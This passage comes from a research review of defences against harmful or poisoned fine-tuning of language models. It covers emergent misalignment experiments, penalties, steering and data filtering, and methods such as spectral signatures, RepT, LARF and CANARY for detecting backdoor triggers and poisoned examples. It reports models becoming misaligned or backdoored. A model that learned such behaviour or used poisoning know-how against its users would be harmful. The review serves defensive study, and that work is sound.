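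One experiment did involve harmful data. Nam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using either their method or ordinary fine-tuning, then gave both models five steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests, the model trained with their method complied with 5.8%, compared with 34.8% for the other model. On a second set, the figures were 10% and 55%. The method made refusals harder to undo, at least for the first five steps. But the method was not used during the harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether it can protect a model from bad examples mixed into its own training data.

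## Does holding hidden states near the original model protect it?

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned language models on harmful answers while penalising changes to their hidden states. The penalty gave almost no protection, perhaps because it was too weak. A penalty on changes to the output worked much better, but it also stopped the model from learning an unusual task. Another group got good results by restraining only 20 selected features of the hidden states, and this worked better at an intermediate layer than at the last one.

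### Emergent misalignment as a test

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior spreads beyond the subject of the training data. They found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such a model might suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question.

Kaczér and colleagues used this effect to compare several defences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on four sets of 5,400 examples. One set paired programming requests with code with hidden security flaws. The other three gave subtly harmful advice on legal, medical or security matters. All the answers were bad, so the contamination rate was 100%. The researchers also trained control models on harmless answers in the same four fields.

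Each model then answered 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. To measure how well the models had learned the training task, the researchers also asked them 30 held-out questions from each field and counted the harmful answers.

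Their ideal method would prevent harm on general questions while still letting the model learn the harmful answers in its training set. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model, and did not want the defence to block unusual tasks. A developer whose data contains accidental errors would also want the model to resist the bad answers in the training field.

### Two penalties

Two of the defences add a penalty to the training loss. The first, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), compares the model's hidden states with those of the original model on the same training text:

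L = L(task) + λ · ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x is the vector formed by concatenating the hidden states from every fifth layer at all token positions, and x₀ is the same vector from the original model. If one entry of x has moved by 1, another by 2, and the rest have not changed, the penalty is λ · (1 + 4) = 5λ. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the penalty covers five or six layers spread through its full depth.

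The second penalty compares outputs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

L = L(task) + λ · Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / p₀(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. p(t) is the probability the model now gives to t, and p₀(t) is the probability the original model gave it. For the question about Australia's capital, the original model gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.05. If training shifts these to 0.80 and 0.15, the KL divergence is about 0.07. If training swaps them, the divergence is about 2.5, so penalizing it discourages reversals much more than small shifts.

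The KL penalty lets the hidden states change as long as the output stays close to the original model's, while LDIFS directly penalizes changes in the hidden states. Both are easy to compute with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices gives back the original model.

### Steering, prompts and safe examples

Preventive steering uses a persona vector, a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a character trait. To build and use one for "evil", the researchers did the following:

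1. They asked the model a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) telling it to be evil and once with a prompt telling it to be helpful.
2. They kept the questions for which a language-model judge agreed that the first answer was evil and the second was good.
3. They averaged the hidden states at one layer over each group of answers and subtracted the helpful average from the evil one. The result is the persona vector e.
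4. During fine-tuning, they added α · e to the hidden states at that layer in every forward pass. After training, they stopped adding it.

Adding a vector that pushes a model's hidden states toward evil during training can protect the model from harmful data. Suppose the harmful training answers are easiest to predict when a hidden state lies 5 units along the evil direction, and the original model's state lies at 0. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply those 5 units. If the added vector already supplies them, moving the weights in that direction would not make the answers easier to predict. When the vector is removed after training, the state returns to 0.

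Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a prompt. During training, the researchers replaced the system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The harmful answers then fit the instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to become harmful in general. The researchers did not use the evil prompt at test time.

The last defence, interleaving, mixes safe examples into the training data. In the simplest version, the researchers added a random sample from a public collection of harmless requests and answers, equal to 5% of the training set. In a more selective version, they first scored each candidate:

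s = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.6, the score is about 0.6. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model finds hard to predict, so training on them pulls against misalignment. The misaligned models used for scoring had never seen the dataset under test. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers filtered these out by looking for words such as "sorry" near the start.

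### Results on harmful data

The table shows the 7B model's results. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of general questions that got a misaligned answer, with one column for each training set. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful answers in the training field and the percentage of incoherent answers to general questions, each averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Harmful in field | Incoherent |
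|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Harmful answers, no defence | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Preventive steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
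| Random safe examples | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safe examples | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

LDIFS made no real difference to any of these measures. On average, preventive steering cut emergent misalignment by 96.6%, using selected safe examples cut it by 94.3%, and the KL penalty cut it by about 91.5%. Inoculation prompting cut it by less than half.

The selected examples kept harm from spreading beyond the training field but did nothing to stop the model from learning the harmful answers. That is an advantage for a customer-facing fine-tuning service, but not for a developer with corrupted data, who doesn't want the model to learn those answers. The KL penalty and preventive steering reduced harm within the training field as well, by roughly a third to a half.

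Preventive steering did this more strongly in the 32B model. Compared with no defence, it reduced harmful answers from 64.3% to 3.2% on new medical questions and from 31.3% to 0.9% on legal questions, but only from 56.7% to 46.3% on code. Inoculation prompting also worked better in the larger model, leaving between 1.6% and 6.3% of general answers misaligned, compared with 4.2% to 40.8% without a defence. Selected safe examples worked less well at a 5% share, leaving up to 7.9% of answers misaligned, but at a 50% share they left no more than 0.4%. The researchers did not report LDIFS results for this model.

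Small differences between these figures mean little, because most of the figures come from single training runs. For example, the paper gives two results for the KL penalty at the same strength on the legal data, 2.21% in the main comparison and 2.96% in a separate series of tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, which is another reason for caution. The gap between LDIFS and the KL penalty is far too large for either problem to explain.

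Safe examples may also hide some of the harm. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when a system prompt about coding made the test resemble the original training data, the model gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. These safe examples came after the harmful ones instead of alongside them, but Kaczér and colleagues' general questions could miss a similar problem.

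### Was the LDIFS penalty too weak?

Kaczér and colleagues first tried LDIFS with λ set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. On the legal data, misalignment stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%. Since λ made almost no difference, they used the largest value in the main comparison.

By contrast, strengthening the KL penalty on the same data reduced misalignment from 23.5% at λ = 0.01 to 18.4% at 0.03, about 3% at 0.1 and 0.04% at 0.3. Harmful answers to new legal questions also fell, from 22.1% to 0.6%.

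LDIFS had no similar effect at any strength. The model learned the harmful answers as well as before and was just as incoherent. If the penalty had held the hidden states firmly in place, the model should have had trouble learning anything new. The penalty was probably too weak to restrain them, and if so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether restraint would work. Measuring how far the hidden states moved with and without the penalty would show whether it was too weak.

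The strength of the penalty depends on how the differences between hidden states are computed, as well as on λ. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B contains 3,584 numbers, so for the same λ, a program that averages the squared differences over them applies a penalty 3,584 times weaker than one that adds them up. The original version of LDIFS also scales each layer's features to length 1 before comparing them, unlike the formula above.

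That version comes from image models. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, wanted to stop a model from losing old abilities while it learned a new task from clean data. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and found that 10 generally worked best. In one experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs, then trained linear classifiers on its features for eight other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on those eight tasks by 5.7 points. LDIFS raised it by 0.9 points, while accuracy on the satellite photographs was only 0.2 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Holding hidden states near the original can therefore preserve a model's existing abilities, at least in this setting, but nobody has shown that it stops a model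 from learning the wrong things from corrupted data.

A simpler way to stay near the original model is to lower the learning rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task. Kaczér and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, so their comparison does not show how much the penalties help beyond what a lower learning rate achieves.

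### The cost on harmless tasks

A defence that prevented all learning would also score well on the harmful data, so Kaczér and colleagues added three harmless tasks to measure how much a defence hinders learning from clean data.

The first task was arithmetic with redefined symbols. At tier 1, the plus and times signs swap meanings, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 means (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2 in ordinary notation, which equals 8. Higher tiers redefine more symbols. The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, taught to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning.

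| Method | Redefined arithmetic, tier 1 | Faroese questions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 66.33 |
| Ordinary training | 30.00 | 41.60 | 90.66 |
| LDIFS | 29.40 | 39.45 | not tested |
| KL penalty | 0.00 | 44.55 | 87.66 |
| Preventive steering | 34.88 | 48.80 | 38.33 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.60 | 43.00 | 91.00 |
| Random safe examples, 5% | 28.52 | 40.90 | 91.30 |

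With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the redefined symbols. It scored exactly the same as the untrained model at tiers 1, 2 and 3, but it did slightly better on the Faroese questions than the model given ordinary training.

The formula suggests a reason. Raising an answer's probability to 0.9 adds about 1.8 units of KL divergence if it starts at 0.1, but about 5.9 if it starts at 0.001. A model that has learned ordinary arithmetic gives almost no probability to 4 + 2 = 8. But the answer to a Faroese question appears in the passage, so the original model may already give it a fairly high probability, even if it words its reply differently and gets no credit.

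This also shows the limits of the KL penalty as a defence against wrong answers, since it penalises any answer to which the original model assigns low probability. It would help against "Sydney", because the original model already gives Canberra a higher probability. But where the original model is wrong and the training data are right, it would penalise the correction just as strongly.

Preventive steering had the opposite pattern. It did no harm when the model learned from written answers. On the Faroese questions it averaged 48.9% over five runs, against 40.7% for ordinary training, though the researchers do not know why it helped. In reinforcement learning, however, it cut accuracy from 90.66% to 38.33%, well below the score before training. Even at a fifth of the strength, the model learned nothing and scored 66.00%. The reinforcement learning figures are averages over three runs. Steering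 probably does harm in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts, which the added vector makes worse, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the answers it learns from are fixed.

Adding safe examples did not clearly reduce performance on any of the three tasks. It adds about 5% to the training time, and the selective version also requires scoring the candidates once. The researchers estimate that scoring takes about 0.7 hours on one processor, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs.

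### Pushing toward or away from a trait

If preventive steering works because the added vector supplies an unwanted shift that the weights would otherwise learn, then steering in the opposite direction should make them learn a larger one. In the earlier example, subtracting 5 units during training would require the weights to supply 10, and all 10 would remain when the steering stopped.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar effect when they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Steering raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Steering along random directions caused no increase, and the result held over three runs at each size. They offer a different explanation,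 arguing that removing the direction helps only when the direction gives the model a shortcut for learning the task, and that with openly harmful advice the direction is one part of a broader solution.

Removing the direction altogether is a different operation from steering away from it. For a direction e of length 1, it replaces each hidden state h with

h − (h · e) · e

so that the component along e is always zero. The weights can't compensate, because any change they make along e disappears before it can affect the output. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small group of such directions in every forward pass of fine-tuning. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.5% when the researchers removed the same number of random directions at the same layers.

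These methods depend on finding the right direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice. Removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code increased the model's misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A developer who doesn't know how the data are corrupted could not be sure of having the right direction. However, Kaczér and colleagues' vector, which came from prompts instead of a harmful dataset, worked on all four of their training sets.

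The fine-tuning method also affects misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA training but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues tested their defences only with LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

### Holding only the features that matter

*BLOCK-EM* restrains hidden states much more selectively than LDIFS. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and looked for features whose activity had changed at layer 20 of 32. They then tested whether strengthening or weakening each feature could make the original model misbehave and repair the misaligned one. They kept the 20 features with the most reliable effects.

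Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

λ · [Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)²]

where z is a feature's activity in the model under training and z₀ its activity in the original. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. If a harmful feature rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If it falls from 2 to 1, there is no penalty. A distance measure like the one in LDIFS would penalise both changes.

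One setting reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, but it raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the training task by about 4% of its original level. The method balanced safety and learning better than the KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventive steering.

The choice of features was essential. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most helped only partly. As in Asiaee's experiments, the size of a change did not reliably indicate its importance. A penalty that treats all changes alike may restrain the few harmful ones only when it is strong enough to obstruct ordinary learning too.

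### Late layers and intermediate layers

Kaczér and colleagues did not test a penalty on late layers alone. Mukhoti and colleagues tested one in CLIP and found that it failed to keep features in the rest of the network near their original values. They concluded that earlier layers also hold knowledge worth preserving. However, their comparison is biased towards a penalty across the whole network, because it measures the same distance that this penalty is designed to reduce.

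*BLOCK-EM* provides a more direct test by repeating its whole procedure at layer 32, the last layer, selecting new features there and penalising those. This was much less effective than the penalty at layer 20. The comparison is a limited form of the experiment most needed to test the late-layer idea.

This evidence may not be decisive. The autoencoder for layer 32 came from the base version of Llama, not the instruction-tuned one, so it may have described the features less accurately. The training answers were all bad, and the test measured how far the harm spread. That spread may depend on different layers than the loss of accuracy caused by wrong labels. A penalty on the last hidden state also sends gradients back through every layer, so it limits what reaches the output but affects early weights as well as late ones.

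In another experiment, the researchers did restrain the late weights by freezing layers 21 to 32 and training only the layers below. The frozen layers make up more than a third of the model and are where the damage is said to gather. Freezing them gave almost no protection without the feature penalty. In that case, 38% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 40% when all the layers could change.

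However, freezing those layers helped when combined with the penalty at layer 20. Misalignment fell to 3% with hardly any increase in incoherent answers, whereas the penalty alone made 12% of answers incoherent when it was strong enough to reduce misalignment to a similar level. Without freezing, the later layers had probably been adapting to the restrained hidden states in ways that made answers incoherent.

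The late layers also do not explain why misalignment returned with longer training, since it returned even when they were frozen. The researchers ran a further test on a model trained with all its layers free, in which about 32% of answers had become misaligned again. As the model generated each token, they replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's, leaving the weights of the later layers unchanged. The model then produced no misaligned answers, even though those later layers had also been trained on the bad advice.

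## Can hidden states pick out the corrupted examples?

Hidden states can pick out corrupted examples when those examples have something in common, such as a trigger phrase or the same factual error. Given one bad answer, a method called RepT ranked nearly all of 250 poisoned examples above 4,750 clean ones. Removing the suspected examples and retraining has worked very well for image classifiers with backdoors, but in language models it has often improved safety by only a few percentage points. The clearest signal often came from the model's middle layers rather than its last ones.

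### Spectral signatures

Some methods identify corrupted examples by their loss or by whether several models agree on them. Others use hidden states, an approach researchers first tried on image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a small mark, such as a single grey pixel, to photographs of planes and labelled them "bird". A network trained on these images learns to detect the mark because it predicts the label. The hidden states of the marked planes should therefore share a strong component that those of real birds lack.

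Their method looks for this component, which they call a spectral signature:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take the hidden states of all the images with one label, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction along which these hidden states vary most, using singular value decomposition.
4. Score each image by its squared coordinate along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

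Suppose 19 real birds have a coordinate of 0 along this direction and one marked plane has a coordinate of 10. The mean is 0.5, so each bird scores 0.25 and the plane scores 90.25.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method left at most 7 poisoned images in the data when they added 500, and between 0 and 57 when they added 250. Before the removal, the mark fooled the network between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After retraining, that rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

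The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it removes one and a half times that many from each class. With a limit of 250, the algorithm as written discards 3,750 images across ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 92% and 93%, so removing the clean images did little harm here.

The researchers also proved that a cut-off along this direction separates the two groups almost completely if

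‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ is the mean hidden state of each group, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the two means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. If 1% are poisoned, they must be about 24 apart. The method can work with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but rarer poison is harder to find. For a share as small as that of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, the required gap would be well over a thousand standard deviations.

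Corrupted examples may not separate from clean ones in the hidden states. Random label errors share no common feature. Dankers and Titov's results also suggest that, by the last layers, a memorised error may look like an ordinary member of the wrong class.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to code models, where every attack tested succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. These models had labels to divide the data by, but a chat model that writes free text does not, so finding its bad examples requires a different approach.

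### Tracing a bad answer to its source

RepT, short for representation gradient tracing, starts from a bad answer that the finished model has already given. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, designed it to rank the training examples by how closely they resemble that answer:

1. Run a small set of examples through the model and compare the hidden states of neighbouring layers. Choose the layer where they differ most. If no single layer stands out, choose the last one.
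2. At that layer, record the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, which serves as a summary of the question.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer. This indicates how the hidden state would have to change to make the answer more likely.
4. Join the two vectors into one, called a signature.
5. Compute a signature for every training example in the same way, and rank the examples by their cosine similarity to the signature of the bad answer.

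Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model answers that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the signature of this answer is (3, 1, 0, 2), where the first two numbers come from the question and the last two from the answer. A training example with a similar question might have the signature (3, 0, 0, 2) if its answer is "Sydney" and (3, 0, 2, 0) if its answer is "Canberra". Their similarities to the model's signature are 0.96 and 0.67. With only the two numbers from the question, both would score 0.95, so distinguishing the wrong example from the right one requires the gradient, which supplies the other two numbers.

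Li and colleagues built two kinds of training set, each with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. In one, the poisoned examples were harmful requests with answers that complied. In the other, they had a trigger in the prompt and an insult in the answer. The researchers compared RepT with several methods based on weight gradients. Influence functions combine these gradients with the curvature of the loss to estimate how the model would change if one example counted for more. LESS compares the directions of compressed gradients. The table shows the percentage of each method's 250 top-ranked examples that were poisoned, compared with 5% expected from random selection.

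| Model | Poisoned examples | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 10.0 | 24.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trigger | 5.8 | 7.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 10.7 | 29.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trigger | 4.8 | 7.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | 23.1 | 24.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trigger | 4.2 | 4.9 | 99.9 |

LESS did better at the top of its list. For harmful answers in Llama-2-7B, 90% of its first ten picks were correct. RepT was also fast, taking 0.37 hours on that model, compared with 0.56 for LESS and about 20 for influence functions.

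RepT also detected factual errors. In each set of 1,000 examples, 100 contained the same substitution, either sodium for silver or Korea for Canada. Of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest, 88% to 98% contained the error, compared with 28% to 43% for influence functions.

In all these tests, the poisoned examples closely resembled one another. A developer who had seen the trigger, or the word "Korea" in an answer about Canada, might have found most of them with a text search. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple word matching rivalled or beat influence-based methods at tracing facts. RepT was not compared with word matching, and none of the tests used errors that were unrelated to one another.

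RepT also needs someone to notice a bad answer first. Otherwise, a developer has to look for examples that stand out by themselves, which can be much harder. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that common filters missed most planted examples when applied to several representations of the data. The best F1 score, which balances missed examples against false alarms, was 0.378.

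Li and colleagues show how well RepT ranks examples, but they did not retrain the models without the examples it found. They leave that to future work, so their results don't show how much of the damage retraining could repair.

### From a good ranking to a better model

An accurate ranking of training examples does not always make the best filter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples with influence functions and retrained the model without a fifth of them, using 12 random seeds for each test. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

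The benefit was small partly because all the remaining examples were also bad. Training on only 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. When a dataset contains far more bad examples than a model needs to learn the behaviour, a filter has to catch nearly all of them.

The researchers also tried a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. They compared influence functions with WildGuard, a separate model that classifies text as harmful or safe, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and influence functions 0.917, yet filtering with influence functions reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Some bad examples do more harm than others, so a filter can make up for missing some of them by catching the most harmful.

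Those scores came from the gradients of the weights. Kowal and colleagues tested scores that use only hidden states. They started with a persona vector v, like the one for "evil" that Kaczér and colleagues used for steering, and gave each training example the score

v · a(training answer) − v · a(model's own answer)

where a is the hidden state at one layer. If a training answer lies 3 units along the evil direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt already lies at 2.5, the score is only 0.5, because the example would teach the model little that is new. A training answer at 2 units scores 2 if the model's own answer lies at 0. A cheaper version leaves out the second term, so the model doesn't have to write its own answers. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the cheaper version, 142 with the full formula and 1,161 with influence functions.

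The experiments used four training sets in which half the examples were bad, including incorrect medical advice and insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case. The two hidden-state scores did about as well as influence functions in many of the tests. A slower method that combined the persona vector with the gradients of the weights gave the best results.

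This approach doesn't require a particular bad answer, but the developer still has to know which trait to look for. It probably wouldn't help much against scattered factual mistakes, which have no trait in common.

### Filtering examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. The examples responsible are not corrupted in the usual sense, because their answers may be perfectly good, but they are just as hard to find by reading them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, a different team from the one behind RepT, developed a method called LARF to remove them. It begins by finding the layer that most affects refusals:

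1. Write harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. The researchers used 110.
2. Strengthen one layer by multiplying its weights by 1.1, and count how many of the instructions the model refuses. Weaken the layer by multiplying its original weights by 0.9, and count again.
3. Divide the difference between the two counts by 0.1, the size of the change.
4. Repeat with weights multiplied by 1.2 and 0.8, dividing by 0.2, and keep the larger result.
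5. Do the same for the other layers, and choose the one with the highest result.

In Llama-3-8B, layer 13 had the highest result, 370. This means the stronger version refused 37 more instructions than the weaker one after a 10% change, or 74 more after a 20% change.

LARF then averages the hidden states at the chosen layer for 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and again for the same requests paired with harmful answers. Each training example gets the score

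similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the refusal average

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

The chosen layers were mostly in the middle of the network. They were layer 13 of 32 in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Mistral, layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 21 in Phi-3-mini. Only Qwen2's chosen layer, layer 25, was close to the output. The researchers skipped the first ten layers because earlier work had found little sign of safety behaviour there, so the search could not have picked an early layer.

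They also checked whether the chosen layer was best for ranking examples. For each layer of Llama-3-8B from 11 to 31, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 examples ranked as most damaging using that layer. The examples selected using layer 13 did the most harm, so the late layers gave a weaker signal.

LARF scores identify examples that affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench. After training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, it complied with 18.5%. When the 1,000 examples with the highest LARF scores were used instead, it complied with 39%, and with the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, it complied with none.

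Filtering a normal training set had a smaller effect. The researchers took 10,000 examples for each of three tasks, removed 2,000 either at random or with LARF, and fine-tuned the models on the rest. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst rating, with random removal listed first and LARF second.

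| Model | Code | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.00 → 22.00 | 29.25 → 28.75 | 18.75 → 18.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.50 → 10.25 | 11.00 → 10.25 | 14.50 → 14.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.50 → 31.50 | 25.75 → 20.50 | 26.25 → 25.50 |

LARF's advantage ranged from zero to 6 points. Scores on the training tasks stayed within one point of those with random removal. Among larger models trained on the medical questions, the harm rate fell by 6 points in Qwen2.5-72B but by less than one point in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

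The fraction of the damage that filtering prevented is unknown, because the paper does not report GPT-4o's ratings of the models before fine-tuning. A different judge rated the original Qwen2.5-7B's answers to about 9% of the same requests as harmful. If the two judges are roughly comparable, most of the damage to that model remained after filtering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

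LARF's scores may also partly reflect answer length. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that scored highest for Llama-3-8B had answers averaging 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole set, and those answers were more likely to be lists. The researchers suggest that such long answers disrupt a model's tendency to refuse briefly. If so, simply removing the longest answers might achieve some of the same benefit, but they did not test this.

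### Flagging a contaminated model

CANARY checks a finished model instead of individual examples. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, designed it for someone who receives a fine-tuned model and also has the original, but has not seen the training data. It works as follows:

1. Run 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models, and record the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's.
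3. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that *BLOCK-EM* used, and set to zero the features that seem to reflect style or formatting.
4. Square the remaining numbers, add them up, and average the result over the prompts. Flag the model if this score is well above the scores of models fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice in which 1% to 20% of the examples were harmful. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every contamination rate. A test based on the text the models wrote detected nothing below 7.5% contamination, even though it amplified the differences between the models. Fine-tuning on random tokens or on a harmless legal persona did not raise CANARY's score.

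CANARY was less reliable in other settings. At 5% contamination, its AUROC for SmolLM2-1.7B was about 0.82, because that model's scores varied much more between clean runs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA, it was between 0.82 and 0.86. Many developers use LoRA, which changes the hidden states less and so gives CANARY less to detect.

The gap between clean and contaminated models was also about as wide at 1% contamination as at 20%. CANARY's score may therefore detect contamination without measuring its extent. This is odd if the score measures a harmful shift, which should grow with the number of harmful examples.

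It is also unclear whether the hidden states were necessary. In a separate test, Parekh used CANARY's scores to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. CANARY had an AUROC of 0.96, but so did the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, which is simpler to compute. Parekh did not compare the two at flagging contaminated models.

CANARY can also help repair a model. Parekh found the features that had become most active in a model with 5% contamination and set them to zero whenever the model generated text. Harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. If a clean model would have given no harmful answers, the recovery fraction is about 0.86.

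The 70% starting rate is puzzling, because the text-based test showed almost no harm at the same contamination rate. The two experiments may have used different prompts, but the paper does not explain why the results differ. The repair does not change the model's weights or identify the harmful training examples, so a developer who wants to retrain on clean data still needs a way to find them.

CANARY requires a trusted copy of the original model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead trains a public model, possibly from another family, to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on harmless text. If that text never triggers the hidden behaviour, the public model cannot learn it, so a prompt that triggers it should produce a large difference between the two models.

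### Which layer carries the best signal?

Computing influence from every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory, so researchers have often used only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that the first layer, which turns words into vectors, works better. They blamed the weakness of the last layer on cancellation. Suppose one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5. The weight does not move, yet both examples appear to have a strong influence. They measured this with

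C = (total size of the pushes from all examples) / (distance the weights moved)

In a small network that sorted news stories by topic, C was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. Different examples also produced more similar gradients in the last layer, which makes the examples harder to tell apart.

To test the layers, Yeh and colleagues used each one to rank the training examples by how much they helped a particular prediction, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the network. The score for the right class fell by an average of 0.077 with the first layer's ranking and 0.016 with the last layer's, so the first layer's ranking was better at identifying the examples that mattered. This works even though the first layer represents only single words, because its gradient passes back through all the later layers and carries information from them. The researchers caution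 that their findings on the last layer may not apply to models that generate text.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested more layers and larger models. They added errors to eight sets of language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned four models on them, and scored the training examples at different layers using several influence methods. They then removed the 30% with the worst scores and retrained, repeating each test ten times. The table shows which attention layers worked best, with layers numbered from 0.

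| Model | Number of layers | Best layers |
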